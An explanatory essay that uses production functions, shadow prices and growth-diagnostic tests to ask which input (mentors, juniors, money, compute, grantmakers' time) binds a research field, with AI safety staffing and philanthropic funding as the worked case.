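# Finding a Research Field's Binding Constraint with Complementary Inputs and Shadow Prices

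## What a research field runs on, and what it means for one input to bind

A research field is a set of people and institutions that work on related questions and build on one another's results. Like a farm or a factory, it turns inputs into an output. An input is anything the field uses to produce research, such as researchers' hours, experienced supervisors' attention, money, computers, or the time of the staff who decide on grants. The output is new knowledge that somebody can use. Economists developed their theory of production for goods like wheat and steel, but it also applies to people deciding how to help a research field. A donor with a million dollars, a foundation that could hire one more person, and a career adviser talking to a physicist who would consider switching fields can each add one more unit of some input, and have to choose which.

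The best input to add depends on what the field already has. An extra doctoral student helps a lot if a professor has three good projects and nobody to run them, but barely helps if the professor's eleven students already wait a month for a meeting. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input, with the other inputs held fixed, that input's marginal product. It can be very different from the average output per unit. A field may owe nearly all its results to its professors and still gain little from adding another if there are no students or laboratory for her to work with.

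Five inputs do most of the work in the fields that concern donors and advisers:

- Junior researchers' time. Juniors run the experiments, write the code and check the proofs.
- Mentors' time. A mentor is an experienced researcher able to set a research direction and supervise juniors. Mentors also do research of their own, so an hour of supervision usually costs an hour of that.
- Money. Nobody runs an experiment on money itself. It belongs on the list because it buys the other inputs, where they are for sale.
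- Compute, meaning computing power. In other sciences telescope time or laboratory benches play the same part.
- Grantmakers' time. A grantmaker finds, assesses and awards grants for a funder.

A longer list could include administrators, people able to found new organisations, and access to things outsiders cannot buy, such as the inner workings of a company's AI system.

### How a dollar becomes research

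A donor who wants to pay for research in a young field may never spend the money. Coefficient Giving (2025), a large American philanthropic organisation that also advises other donors, reports that wealthy people often say they give modestly because they aren't confident they can find outstanding opportunities. This explanation is believable, though an adviser has some interest in hearing it.

If the donor gives the dollar to a foundation, a grantmaker has to find the project or read its application, talk to the people behind it, judge whether the work is good, and get a colleague to agree. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that, twelve days after the first conversation, the organisation approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute. By then it had shortened its procedure so that a typical grant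 needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It gives this case as an example of its new speed, so most grants presumably take longer. People disagree about whether grantmakers' time is what holds up AI safety in particular.

The research organisation that receives the dollar must then plan, advertise jobs and perhaps find a bigger office. Coefficient Giving cites this delay as a reason to pay out early, since an organisation needs time to expand and so can do more with money today than with the same money in two years. When it tries to hire, the organisation may find nobody suitable, or may lose a suitable candidate to a better-paid job at a company.

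If the organisation does hire, the new researcher needs a mentor unless she is already experienced, and the mentor may have no time left. A stall at this step is hard to see from outside, because the organisation has spent the money and filled the post, even if the researcher is spending her year on a question that a good supervisor would have quickly talked her out of. A well-supervised project can still wait for compute, fail, or end in a paper that nobody uses.

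When money is stuck at one step, adding more at the start mostly lengthens the queue, which is the main reason to care where it is stuck. Money for training buys some research now and some supervision later, because a junior researcher who gets good supervision this year may be a mentor in five years. A lot of money also skips steps. A company that pays its own researchers out of revenue needs no grantmaker, though its researchers still need direction and compute.

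### Expensive, scarce and binding

People who discuss a field's needs tend not to distinguish between an input that is expensive, one that is scarce, and one that binds.

An input is expensive when a unit of it costs a lot. It is scarce, in the textbook sense, when people would use more of it than exists if it were free, which is true of nearly everything. In ordinary talk, "scarce" means something stronger: more of the input is hard to get at any reasonable price. We can't tell from an input being expensive or scarce, in either sense, whether the field would produce more with another unit of it.

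A limit on an input binds when loosening it by one unit would raise output. Economists call the size of that gain the limit's shadow price, and a limit can have one whether or not the input has a market price.

An input can be expensive or scarce without binding, and it can bind without being either. A group may spend two million dollars a year renting processors and have no further experiments worth running on them, so its compute is expensive but does not bind. Perhaps thirty people alive can supervise a thesis in some corner of mathematics, but if only ten students a year want one, thirty is enough. In a laboratory whose only administrator has fallen three months behind on purchase orders, the backlog delays every experiment in the building. Administration binds there, even though she earns an ordinary salary and many people in the city could do her job. A donor should most want to find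 cases like this, because the gain is large and the cost is small.

Price still carries some information. An organisation that keeps paying a high wage for senior researchers probably thinks the last one it hired was worth the wage. But if it is right, hiring one more would add only about as much value as it costs.

Several limits can bind at once, and in a real field several usually do. "The" binding constraint is most usefully defined as the limit whose loosening brings the largest gain relative to what the chooser gives up. The donor gives up dollars and the physicist gives up working years, so the two can look at the same field, reason correctly and settle on different inputs. The answer also depends on the time allowed, because a field can barely change its number of mentors in a month but can train more over ten years.

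### AI safety as a worked case

AI safety is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting against its makers' intentions. It is a good example for these ideas because it is small and growing fast, and its members argue in public about what it lacks. Technical researchers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, test what new systems can do (evaluations), try to work out what happens inside neural networks (interpretability), or design safeguards that would hold even if a system tried to get round them (control). The non-technical work covers law, policy, forecasting and advocacy.

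The best-known head count of the field comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He listed every organisation he could find, estimated the full-time equivalents at each (two half-time workers make one) and added them up. His total was about 1,100, with 600 on technical work and 500 on non-technical work, up from the 300 and 100 he had estimated in 2022.

Many of the employers on his technical list are nonprofits. He counted 31 people at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and 19 at Apollo Research, another evaluator. University groups are mostly smaller, with three to fifteen people each. Some of the largest employers are government bodies. He counted 50 technical and 25 governance staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, and 50 people at the European AI Office. At the companies building the leading systems, he counted 40 technical safety researchers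 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

Readers objected most to the company figures. One thought that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people, and another was surprised that the figures for both it and Anthropic were so small. McAleese said he had looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research and then made an "intuitive guess". He conceded that he could be missing many company staff who work on safety only some of the time. Another reader noticed that his revisions had all gone upward. In 2022 he had estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for 2016 was above 100. The reader suggested that, if the pattern held, the true current number would be 50 to 100 percent higher than his estimate, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers instead of 600. McAleese could partly explain the increase.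 He had added organisations, and he had also started assuming that each one had its present size from the day it was founded, which inflates the early years but doesn't affect 2025.

The same history is a reason for caution about the field's apparent growth, because some of the rise from 400 to 1,100 comes from a longer list. The curves that McAleese fitted to his 2025 data imply slower growth, about 21 percent a year for technical staff and 30 percent for non-technical staff.

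In the comments on a May 2026 forum post by lukeprog (2026), *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Marcus Abramovitch updated McAleese's totals by extending them exponentially and got about 1,400 people. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that this was probably too low because McAleese had undercounted company staff and missed academics who do relevant research. McAleese's method explains the missing academics, since someone who starts from a list of AI safety organisations will not find a computer science professor who works on the same problems under another name.

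The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a newer count in March 2026, in a column that also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to give her their numbers, so she had Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 full-time safety staff, 119 of them at Anthropic, among more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but again gave no figures of their own. Glass.ai included temporary fellows, people who hunt for security flaws in return for rewards, and staff who protect users' mental health, so it counted a broader range of work than McAleese did.

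Replacing McAleese's count of about 105 technical and governance staff at those companies with Glass.ai's 373 raises his total to nearly 1,400, before any growth since 2025. With that growth, the total passes 1,500, still without the missing academics. Some of his other entries may be too high, since broad policy institutes such as the Ada Lovelace Institute do much that not everybody would call AI safety. A range of 1,500 to 2,500 people in 2026 seems a reasonable guess, and nobody has the data to narrow it much.

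The money comes from fewer sources. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began funding AI safety in 2015. Most of the money it gives away comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, made 89 grants in 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives rough figures for eleven such funders, six of which appear here.

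| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | 2 |

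Many of these figures are best guesses. The 2026 figure for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, is double its first-half total, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. Even so, Coefficient Giving accounted for over 70 percent of the 2025 total and should account for more than half in 2026. Grantees combine funders where they can. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its commitments for 2025 came from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others.

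Governments pay for their own institutes, and the companies pay for their own safety teams and do not publish what they spend. An extra grantmaker at a foundation therefore does little, at least directly, for a safety team inside Anthropic, and the foundation and the team may well be short of different things.

Philanthropic funding has grown much faster than the number of people in the field. By its own account, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 (the bulletin's $400 million covers a different set of grants). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and expects to pass $1 billion for the year. That would be about a sixfold rise in two years, while McAleese's growth rates would make the field only a half to two-thirds larger. The comparison somewhat overstates the growth in funding because many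 of the commitments run for years. They include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on control. McAleese had put Redwood at ten people in 2025. Part of its grant will presumably go to compute and higher pay, but Redwood can turn the rest into research only as fast as it finds people to do it.

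## Complementary inputs, marginal value and shadow prices

Whether a field can use another hundred researchers depends on how its inputs combine. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that gives the output for each combination of inputs. Any such formula is crude for research, because nobody has a precise measure of knowledge. But anyone who claims that a field is short of mentors is already assuming something about the formula's shape, and writing the formula down shows what the claim implies.

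As a simple example, suppose output Y depends on two inputs, the number of mentors M and the number of juniors J.

### Three production functions

In the Leontief function, which takes its name from the economist Wassily Leontief, inputs combine only in fixed proportions. If every project needs one mentor and one junior, output is the smaller of the two head counts:

Y = min(M, J)

With 100 mentors and 400 juniors the field runs 100 projects, and 300 juniors have nothing to do.

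Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas introduced a more forgiving formula in 1928:

Y = A · M^a · J^(1−a)

Here A sets the scale, and a, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of mentors. The marginal product of a mentor is a·Y/M. An extra unit of either input adds more when there is more of the other, but it always adds something. With a at one half, doubling the juniors multiplies output by about 1.41, however few mentors there are. If every input earns its marginal product, a is also the share of spending that goes to mentors. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) uses a formula of this kind for the production of ideas, with scientists and research capital (equipment and computing power) as inputs. If those inputs earn their marginal products, spending records for American academic research imply that capital's weight is between about 3 and 20 percent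 in most science and engineering fields.

The third function contains the other two as special cases. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow published it in 1961, and Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, reconstructs their collaboration from archives. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a · M^r + (1−a) · J^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ−1)/σ

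A mentor's marginal product is then a·(Y/M)^(1/σ), and a junior's is (1−a)·(Y/J)^(1/σ).

The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces another. John Hicks and Joan Robinson defined it independently in the early 1930s. In the formal definition, as HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* gives it, a producer moves between combinations of inputs that yield the same output, and σ compares two changes along the way:

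σ = (percentage change in J/M) ÷ (percentage change in the ratio of a mentor's marginal product to a junior's)

When an organisation replaces mentors with juniors while holding its output constant, each remaining mentor becomes more valuable relative to a junior. This happens slowly if σ is high and quickly if σ is low. The CES function becomes the Leontief function at σ = 0 and Cobb-Douglas at σ = 1. As σ grows without limit, the two inputs become perfect substitutes, so one junior is always worth the same fraction of a mentor.

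Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Growiec and Muck, two economists who study the CES function, regard the side of 1 on which σ falls as crucial for long-run growth. It matters for research because of a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the research effort of an AI company as a CES function of research compute and researchers' labour. If σ is below 1 and the company's compute stays fixed, its effort can't rise above a certain level however much labour it adds. If σ is 1 or more, there is no such level. (Their own two estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of 1.)

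A real field has at least five inputs, and HET Website describes three competing definitions of σ for such cases. One holds all the other inputs constant. The other two, by Roy Allen and Michio Morishima, account for them in different ways, and the same pair of inputs can be complements on Allen's measure and substitutes on Morishima's. Anybody who quotes a single σ for mentors and juniors should therefore be able to say what they assume happens to compute and money.

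### From limits to shadow prices

Suppose a field has m mentors and j juniors available. Let V(m, j) be the largest output it can reach with them, which is the maximum of the production function f(M, J) subject to M ≤ m and J ≤ j.

The standard method goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, and it amounts to replacing each limit with a price. Let the field use as many mentors as it likes, but charge it λ units of output for each mentor above m and pay it λ for each one below. Do the same for juniors at a price μ. Output after these charges and payments is the Lagrangian:

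L = f(M, J) + λ(m − M) + μ(j − J)

The prices λ and μ are the multipliers, and neither is negative. If λ is too low, the field wants more mentors than exist. At the right prices, it freely chooses a combination that respects the limits. Setting the derivatives of L with respect to M and J to zero gives two conditions at that choice:

marginal product of a mentor = λ

marginal product of a junior = μ

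A third fact follows in a few steps, which Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, set out for the general case. If the inputs have diminishing returns (more exactly, if f is concave), there are prices at which the largest possible value of L equals V. At the field's best choice, L is V plus the two terms λ(m − M) and μ(j − J). Neither term can be negative, because the field stays within its limits and the prices are zero or more. Their sum can't be positive either, or L would exceed its own largest value. So each term is zero:

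λ(m − M) = 0 and μ(j − J) = 0

This is complementary slackness. If some juniors are idle, then j − J is above zero, so μ must be zero. It follows that if μ is above zero, every junior is at work. The converse does not hold, since a field can have every junior at work and still gain nothing from adding another.

*Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a set of university lecture notes, proves that λ is the shadow price of the limit on mentors. At the best choice V equals L, so ∂V/∂m is the rate at which L changes as m rises. M and J adjust when m rises a little, but L is flat in both at the optimum, so their adjustment doesn't change L to first order. The multipliers adjust too, but each one either multiplies a gap of zero or stays at zero because its limit has room to spare. Only the direct effect remains, which is λ times the rise in m, so ∂V/∂m = λ. In the same way, ∂V/∂j = μ.

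The notes illustrate this with a firm that makes several goods from limited raw materials. The multiplier on a material is the most the firm would pay for another unit of it.

We can check this with the earlier Leontief field, which has 100 mentors and 400 juniors. Each project needs one of each, so the number of projects P must satisfy P ≤ 100 and P ≤ 400. The Lagrangian is P + λ(100 − P) + μ(400 − P), and setting its derivative with respect to P to zero gives λ + μ = 1. Since 300 juniors are idle, μ = 0 and therefore λ = 1, so another mentor adds one project and another junior adds none.

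### One hundred mentors and four hundred juniors

Most fields are less rigid than that, so this example keeps the same head counts but uses a CES function with equal weights (a = ½), in which one mentor and one junior together produce one unit of output. The numbers are invented, though a field of 500 is not far from the 600 technical AI safety staff that McAleese counted in 2025.

With equal weights, a mentor's marginal product here is (J/M)^(1/σ) = (400/100)^(1/σ) times a junior's. Suppose also that a mentor costs $300,000 a year and a junior $100,000. The last column shows how much more output a dollar adds when spent on mentors rather than juniors.

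| σ | Output | One more mentor adds | One more junior adds | Ratio | Ratio per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 16 | 5.33 |
| 0.25 | 125 | 1.23 | 0.005 | 256 | 85 |
| near 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

As σ falls, a mentor's marginal product stays between 0.75 and 1.28, while a junior's collapses. In this example, calling mentors the bottleneck therefore mostly means that another junior would add little.

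The last column also switches from favoring mentors to favoring juniors as σ rises. At σ = 2, a mentor adds twice as much as a junior but costs three times as much, so money does more when spent on juniors. Spending on either does equally well at a σ of about 1.26. Two people who agree on every head count and salary in the field can therefore disagree about what to fund just because they hold different views of σ.

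In the row for σ = 0.5, output is 2 × 100 × 400 ÷ 500 = 160, the mentor's marginal product is ½ × (160/100)² = 1.28, and the junior's is ½ × (160/400)² = 0.08. With $10 million, a donor could hire 100 more juniors and raise output from 160 to about 167, or hire 33 more mentors and raise it to about 200. Because the two inputs are complements, output with 100 mentors stays below 200 however many juniors are hired.

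Adding juniors at this σ also reduces their total earnings if each is paid according to marginal product. Four hundred juniors would earn 400 × 0.08 = 32 units in total, while eight hundred would earn about 20. De La Grandville and Solow (2016) give the general rule behind this in *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth*. With two inputs, constant returns to scale and producers who minimise costs, the faster-growing input's share of income rises if σ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

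Boyd and Vandenberghe prove an upper bound on the gain from a large change in an input. Restated for maximizing output, the gain from loosening a limit by u units is never more than u times the limit's multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.28, adding 33 mentors could raise output by at most about 43, and it raises output by about 40. Adding 300 mentors could raise output by at most 384, and it raises output by 240. A very small shadow price is therefore strong evidence that even a large increase in that input will add little. A large shadow price shows that the first unit is worth having, but not how many more units would be.

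At σ = 0.5 the field could also produce more with the same budget, if it can hire whom it likes. It spends $30 million on mentors and $40 million on juniors. Shifting money towards mentors raises output until the last dollar spent on mentors adds as much as the last dollar spent on juniors, which happens when the ratio of marginal products equals the ratio of pay, 3 to 1. With equal weights this means J/M = 3^σ, or about 1.73 juniors per mentor. The same $70 million then pays for about 148 mentors and 256 juniors, and output rises 17 percent, from 160 to about 188.

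Somebody has to find those 48 mentors, though, and hire them at the pay of the first hundred.

### What a dollar is worth depends on what it can buy

Money needs its own limit in the problem. Let the budget be $70 million and the number of available mentors 100, and measure pay in millions:

L = f(M, J) + κ(70 − 0.3M − 0.1J) + λ(100 − M)

The new multiplier κ is the shadow price of money, the output that another $1 million would add. The conditions for the best choice are now:

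marginal product of a mentor = 0.3κ + λ

marginal product of a junior = 0.1κ

If mentors are plentiful, λ is zero, and κ is the marginal product of either input divided by its pay. At the rebalanced mix of 148 and 256, κ is about 2.7 units per million dollars. If there are only 100 mentors, money can still buy juniors, and κ is 0.08 ÷ 0.1 = 0.8 units per million. With the same production function and budget, money is worth more than three times as much in the first case. For households, the encyclopedia entry *Shadow Prices* similarly defines the shadow price of money as the marginal utility of consumption divided by the price of the good it buys.

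A field that cannot hire more mentors at the going rate might raise the rate. The effect depends on the supply elasticity, which is the percentage increase in available mentors for each 1 percent rise in pay. Suppose that 1 percent higher pay attracts 1 percent more mentors. To get one more, the field raises the pay of all hundred existing mentors by $3,000, which costs $300,000, and pays the newcomer about $300,000. The extra mentor therefore costs about $600,000, and $1 million adds about 2.1 units, which is still more than it would add if spent on juniors. But if attracting one more mentor takes a rise of more than about $13,000 each, or a little over 4 percent, the money adds more when spent on juniors, even though a mentor's marginal product is sixteen times theirs. An employer who can pay the newcomer more without raising everyone else's pay will do better than these figures suggest.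 If the newcomer came from another organisation in the same field, the field gains nothing unless she is more productive in the new job.

With money limited as well, the multiplier on mentors, λ, is 1.28 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, which is less than the mentor's marginal product. It now measures the value of having another mentor available to hire at $300,000. The field gives up three juniors to pay her, and their lost output is already subtracted. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price*, a short paper on linear programming, objects to the textbook definition of a shadow price as the most one should pay for another unit, because some of that unit's costs may already be subtracted from the figure. At 0.8 units per million dollars, 1.04 units are worth $1.3 million, so the field could spend up to about that much on finding and persuading another mentor, in addition to her salary. If it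 treated $1.3 million as the ceiling for salary and search together, it would give up too early.

Grantmakers' time can be analyzed as an input in the same way. Suppose a foundation holds $10 million for this field, beyond the $70 million already flowing, but nobody on its staff has time to award it. The shadow price of that money is zero. The value of a new grantmaker who could award it depends on whom the grantees can hire. She adds about 7 units if only juniors are available, and about 40 if mentors are available at constant pay. People who disagree about whether a field is short of grantmakers therefore often disagree, without saying so, about the supply of researchers.

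The ratio of 16, and the dollar comparison of 5.3 that follows from it, assume equal weights on mentors and juniors, and that assumption deserves more suspicion than σ gets. Equal weights make one mentor to one junior the natural team, so a field with four juniors per mentor looks badly unbalanced. Suppose instead that the natural team is one mentor to four juniors, and that mentors as a group matter as much as juniors as a group. With 100 mentors and 400 juniors, a mentor's marginal product is then four times a junior's whatever σ is, and a dollar spent on mentors buys only 1.3 times as much as a dollar spent on juniors. σ determines how fast marginal products change as a field moves away from balance, but not where balance is.

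### The kink at exact proportions

If the one-to-four team's proportions are strictly fixed, each project needs exactly one mentor and four juniors. A field with 100 mentors and 400 juniors then runs 100 projects and uses everybody. An extra mentor would have no juniors to work with, and an extra junior would have no mentor, so neither would add any output alone. But if one mentor leaves, a project stops, and if one junior leaves, the field loses a quarter of a project's output, assuming the short-handed team continues at reduced scale.

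The Lagrangian, P + λ(100 − P) + μ(400 − 4P), does not determine unique multipliers at this point. Its derivative with respect to P is zero when λ + 4μ = 1. Both limits hold with equality, so complementary slackness does not force either multiplier to be zero. The pair λ = 1 and μ = 0 satisfies every condition, as does the pair λ = 0 and μ = 0.25 and every pair on the line between them. Multipliers equal marginal values only where the best attainable output is a smooth function of the limits, and here it has a corner.

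*Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming* (Ho, 2000) gives each input two prices at the corner. The buying price is the gain from one more unit, which equals the smallest multiplier that satisfies the conditions. The selling price is the loss from one unit fewer, which equals the largest. In this field, the buying price is 0 for both mentors and juniors, and the selling price is 1 for mentors and 0.25 for juniors.

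Ho was concerned that commercial software for linear programming, the branch of optimisation in which every formula is a straight line, printed one set of multipliers without indicating that there were others. In his example, a planner meets three requirements at the lowest possible cost, which is 254. LINDO reported a multiplier of zero for the first requirement, which seems to mean that tightening it wouldn't raise the cost. When Ho tightened it by 0.1, the cost rose by 1.8, or 18 per unit, and when he loosened it by the same amount, the cost didn't change. Managers who read such printouts in the usual way could easily have made mistakes, and he suspected that many had.

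Few research fields sit exactly on a corner, because adding up many groups with different fixed proportions gives a smoother curve than any one group has. But some asymmetry between gains and losses remains. With σ at 0.1 and the field balanced at one mentor to four juniors, adding ten mentors raises output by about 3.8 units, while losing ten lowers it by about 6.3. The drop in output when a senior person leaves is therefore poor evidence of what a new senior hire would add. Also, a balanced field that seems unable to use another mentor or another junior might well be able to use one mentor and four juniors together.

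### When numbers cannot replace skill

All the functions so far treat mentors as equally good, including the 48 whom the field hires with its rebalanced budget. Michael Kremer, an economist who studies poor countries, built a model in which workers differ in skill. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) takes its title from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-rings failed.

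In his model a product takes n tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A worker with a q of 0.95 might do the job perfectly 95 times in 100 and ruin the product the other five, or might always do it slightly badly. Leaving out a term for capital, expected output is

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × n × B

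where B is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. Because skills multiply, small differences grow. With ten tasks, workers of skill 0.95 keep about 60 percent of the product's value and workers of skill 0.9 keep about 35 percent.

Kremer meant the function to have no place for a second person on the same task, since two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. A project might have four tasks for juniors, each done with skill 0.95, and one for a mentor, who chooses the question and the design. With a mentor of skill 0.9, the project yields 73 percent of its potential. With a mentor of skill 0.45, it yields 37 percent, and adding a second mentor of skill 0.45 doesn't change that. If the mentors a field can still hire are much weaker than those it has, the increase from 160 to 188 in the head-count example shrinks, perhaps to nothing.

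Multiplication also affects who should work with whom. Suppose two mentors have skills of 0.9 and 0.5, two juniors have the same two skills, and each mentor-junior pair runs a two-task project. If the strong mentor works with the strong junior, the projects yield 0.81 and 0.25, or 1.06 in total. If each strong person works with a weak partner, both projects yield 0.45, or 0.90 in total. Employers with strong staff therefore gain most from another strong recruit and will bid most for one, so people of similar skill end up together. This is Kremer's explanation for why a secretary at an investment bank earns more than one at a high-street branch.

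Weakness at one step also reduces the value of skill elsewhere. Kremer considers an economy in which the skill of all workers in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, falls by half. Output drops by 75 percent, and so does the reward for being better at any other task, which gives people less reason to improve. Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, makes a similar argument about complementarity, using the example of a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In a research field, the equivalent would be capable juniors who see little point in improving because nobody gives their work a direction.

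Kremer supported the model by showing that it fits ten broad facts about wages, firms and trade, though he conceded that each could have other causes. None of these facts concerns research, where the model fits a single project better than a whole field. Kremer notes that when two people do the same critical task and one serves as backup, like a pilot and co-pilot, their skills no longer reinforce each other, and it is best to pair the strongest person with the weakest. Research has a lot of backup, because several groups can attack one problem and only one has to succeed. If four mentors of skill 0.45, read as a 45 percent chance of success, each try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 91 percent, slightly better than a single mentor of skill 0.9. But this requires four times as many juniors, four times the compute, and someone who can recognise which attempt worked.

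In a variant of Kremer's model where tasks are done in sequence, the most skilled worker comes last, because a mistake at the end ruins the most finished work. His example is Rembrandt's studio, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt did the face and hands if the figure was good enough. This order depends on someone checking the work before the next person starts. If nobody notices a badly chosen research question until the paper is finished, all the work that followed is wasted, so a mentor's time is probably most valuable near the start.

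## Four tests economists use to find a binding constraint

Development economists face the donor's problem for a whole country. A poor country may have bad roads, weak schools, expensive credit and slow courts, and its government can fix only a few of these at a time. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, argued that the government should find the obstacle that holds growth back most and fix it first. They were responding to the Washington Consensus, a standard list of market reforms that had helped some countries a great deal and others hardly at all.

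They begin with a simple model of growth:

growth = s × [r(1 − t) − ρ]

Here r is the return on investment in the country, t is the share of that return that investors expect to lose to taxes or expropriation, ρ is the interest rate they pay, and s measures how willing people are to postpone consumption. Growth may be low because borrowing costs too much, because investors can't keep what they earn, or because there is little worth investing in, perhaps for lack of a complementary input such as skilled workers or roads. The analyst works down this tree and discards branches that do not fit the country.

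An analyst needs evidence to discard a branch. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) offered four tests in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, which they called a "Mindbook" because they wanted to suggest a way of thinking, not a step-by-step manual. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an American government agency that funds development, now uses the same tests because, it says, supply and demand are hard to disentangle.

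### The tests and the countries

A binding input should have a high shadow price, which is the gain from one more unit of it. In the 1990s Brazil and El Salvador both saved little, and their workers had spent fewer years in school than most in Latin America. Those quantities alone would suggest that both countries needed more saving and schooling, but the shadow prices appeared to differ. In 1998 Brazil's overnight interest rate was over 30 percent after inflation, and its foreign debt was 460 percent of its exports. El Salvador had a good credit rating and the lowest real lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, and its banks were lending their spare money to firms in neighbouring countries. Schooling also raised pay far more in Brazil. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that Brazil lacked savings, and perhaps schooling, while El Salvador lacked things worth investing in.

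The comparison between countries matters because an input that is costly to supply can be expensive everywhere. In 2002 the World Bank recommended that Brazil improve its investment climate. Hausmann and colleagues replied that a bad climate would have lowered the return on investment, so investors would not have been borrowing at such high rates. Improving the climate first would mostly push interest rates up further.

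Output should also change when the supply of the binding input changes. Salvadorans working abroad sent home more and more money, reaching 17.6 percent of El Salvador's GDP by 2002. If a lack of savings had been holding investment back, investment should have risen. Instead, domestic saving fell by almost as much as remittances grew, and total investment hardly changed.

*Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) compares Ghana, where schooling grew fast while income per person stagnated, with Thailand, where schooling grew more slowly but income per person rose rapidly. A lack of schooling probably wasn't what held Ghana back. It may have held Thailand back, but Japanese companies were building factories there at the same time, and the boom might not have happened without them.

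A third sign of a binding constraint is that people spend money or effort to get around it. In 2006 Panama began letting companies that moved their headquarters there bring in unlimited foreign staff, and the country grew quickly. By 2010 foreign workers earned 47 percent more than Panamanians with similar schooling, experience and occupations. Santos and Hani infer that employers were paying for skills they could not find locally, though they concede that the foreigners may have differed in ways the data did not record.

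The remaining test looks at which industries thrive. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner compared an economy to a desert, which has many camels and few hippos. Hippos need a lot of water, so an observer who had never measured the rainfall could still guess that water was short. In an economy, the hippos are industries that use a lot of the scarce input. By the estimates Santos and Hani use, South Africa has a larger stock of human capital than Colombia, Mexico or Indonesia, yet skill-intensive industries contribute less to its exports than to theirs. Santos and Hani take this as support for the view that skills are the binding constraint there. Their own account also contains another possible explanation. Apartheid governments subsidised capital, so firms may have chosen machines because they were cheap.

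### The same tests in a research field

Each test has a counterpart in a research field, where the output is good research. The table takes mentors as the suspected input.

| Test | What to look for if mentors bind | What would count against mentors |
|---|---|---|
| The shadow price is high | Organisations would give up far more than a mentor's salary to have one more, such as several junior posts | Organisations turn down capable mentors at ordinary pay, or would rather have the money |
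| Output moves with the input | Groups that gain a mentor by luck go on to do more good work than similar groups that did not | Groups that gain a mentor do no better, or their existing mentors have free hours |
| People work round the shortage | Juniors supervise one another, and groups pay outsiders for advice | Nobody bears any cost to avoid the shortage, although ways of doing so exist |
| Light users do better than heavy users | Work that needs little supervision, such as repeating an established test on new systems, grows faster than work that needs a lot | Work that needs close supervision grows just as fast, or faster |

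The tests need only small changes for other inputs. If compute is the binding constraint, we would expect theory to grow faster than experiments on large models, and experimenters to use small models instead. If grantmakers' time is the constraint, we would expect funders to give money to outsiders to distribute for them.

The workaround test can also help estimate how much an input is worth. If a group willingly pays $50,000 for an outsider's advice in place of a mentor's, that advice is worth at least $50,000 to the group. But if any group can buy equally good advice at that price, a mentor's supervision can't be worth much more than $50,000 to any of them. An expensive or poor workaround is therefore evidence that an input binds, while a cheap and effective one is evidence that the input has a good substitute.

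Randomness matters in the second row because mentors choose where to work. If they join the most promising groups, those groups would have done well anyway. The best evidence would come from a funder that had enough money for only half of a set of equally good applicants and chose among them by lottery.

### How much data a serious test needs

Santos and Hani apply all four tests to a single input, the skills of a country's workers. To find the price of schooling they use a formula from the economist Jacob Mincer:

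log of pay = α + β₁ × years of school + β₂ × years of experience + error

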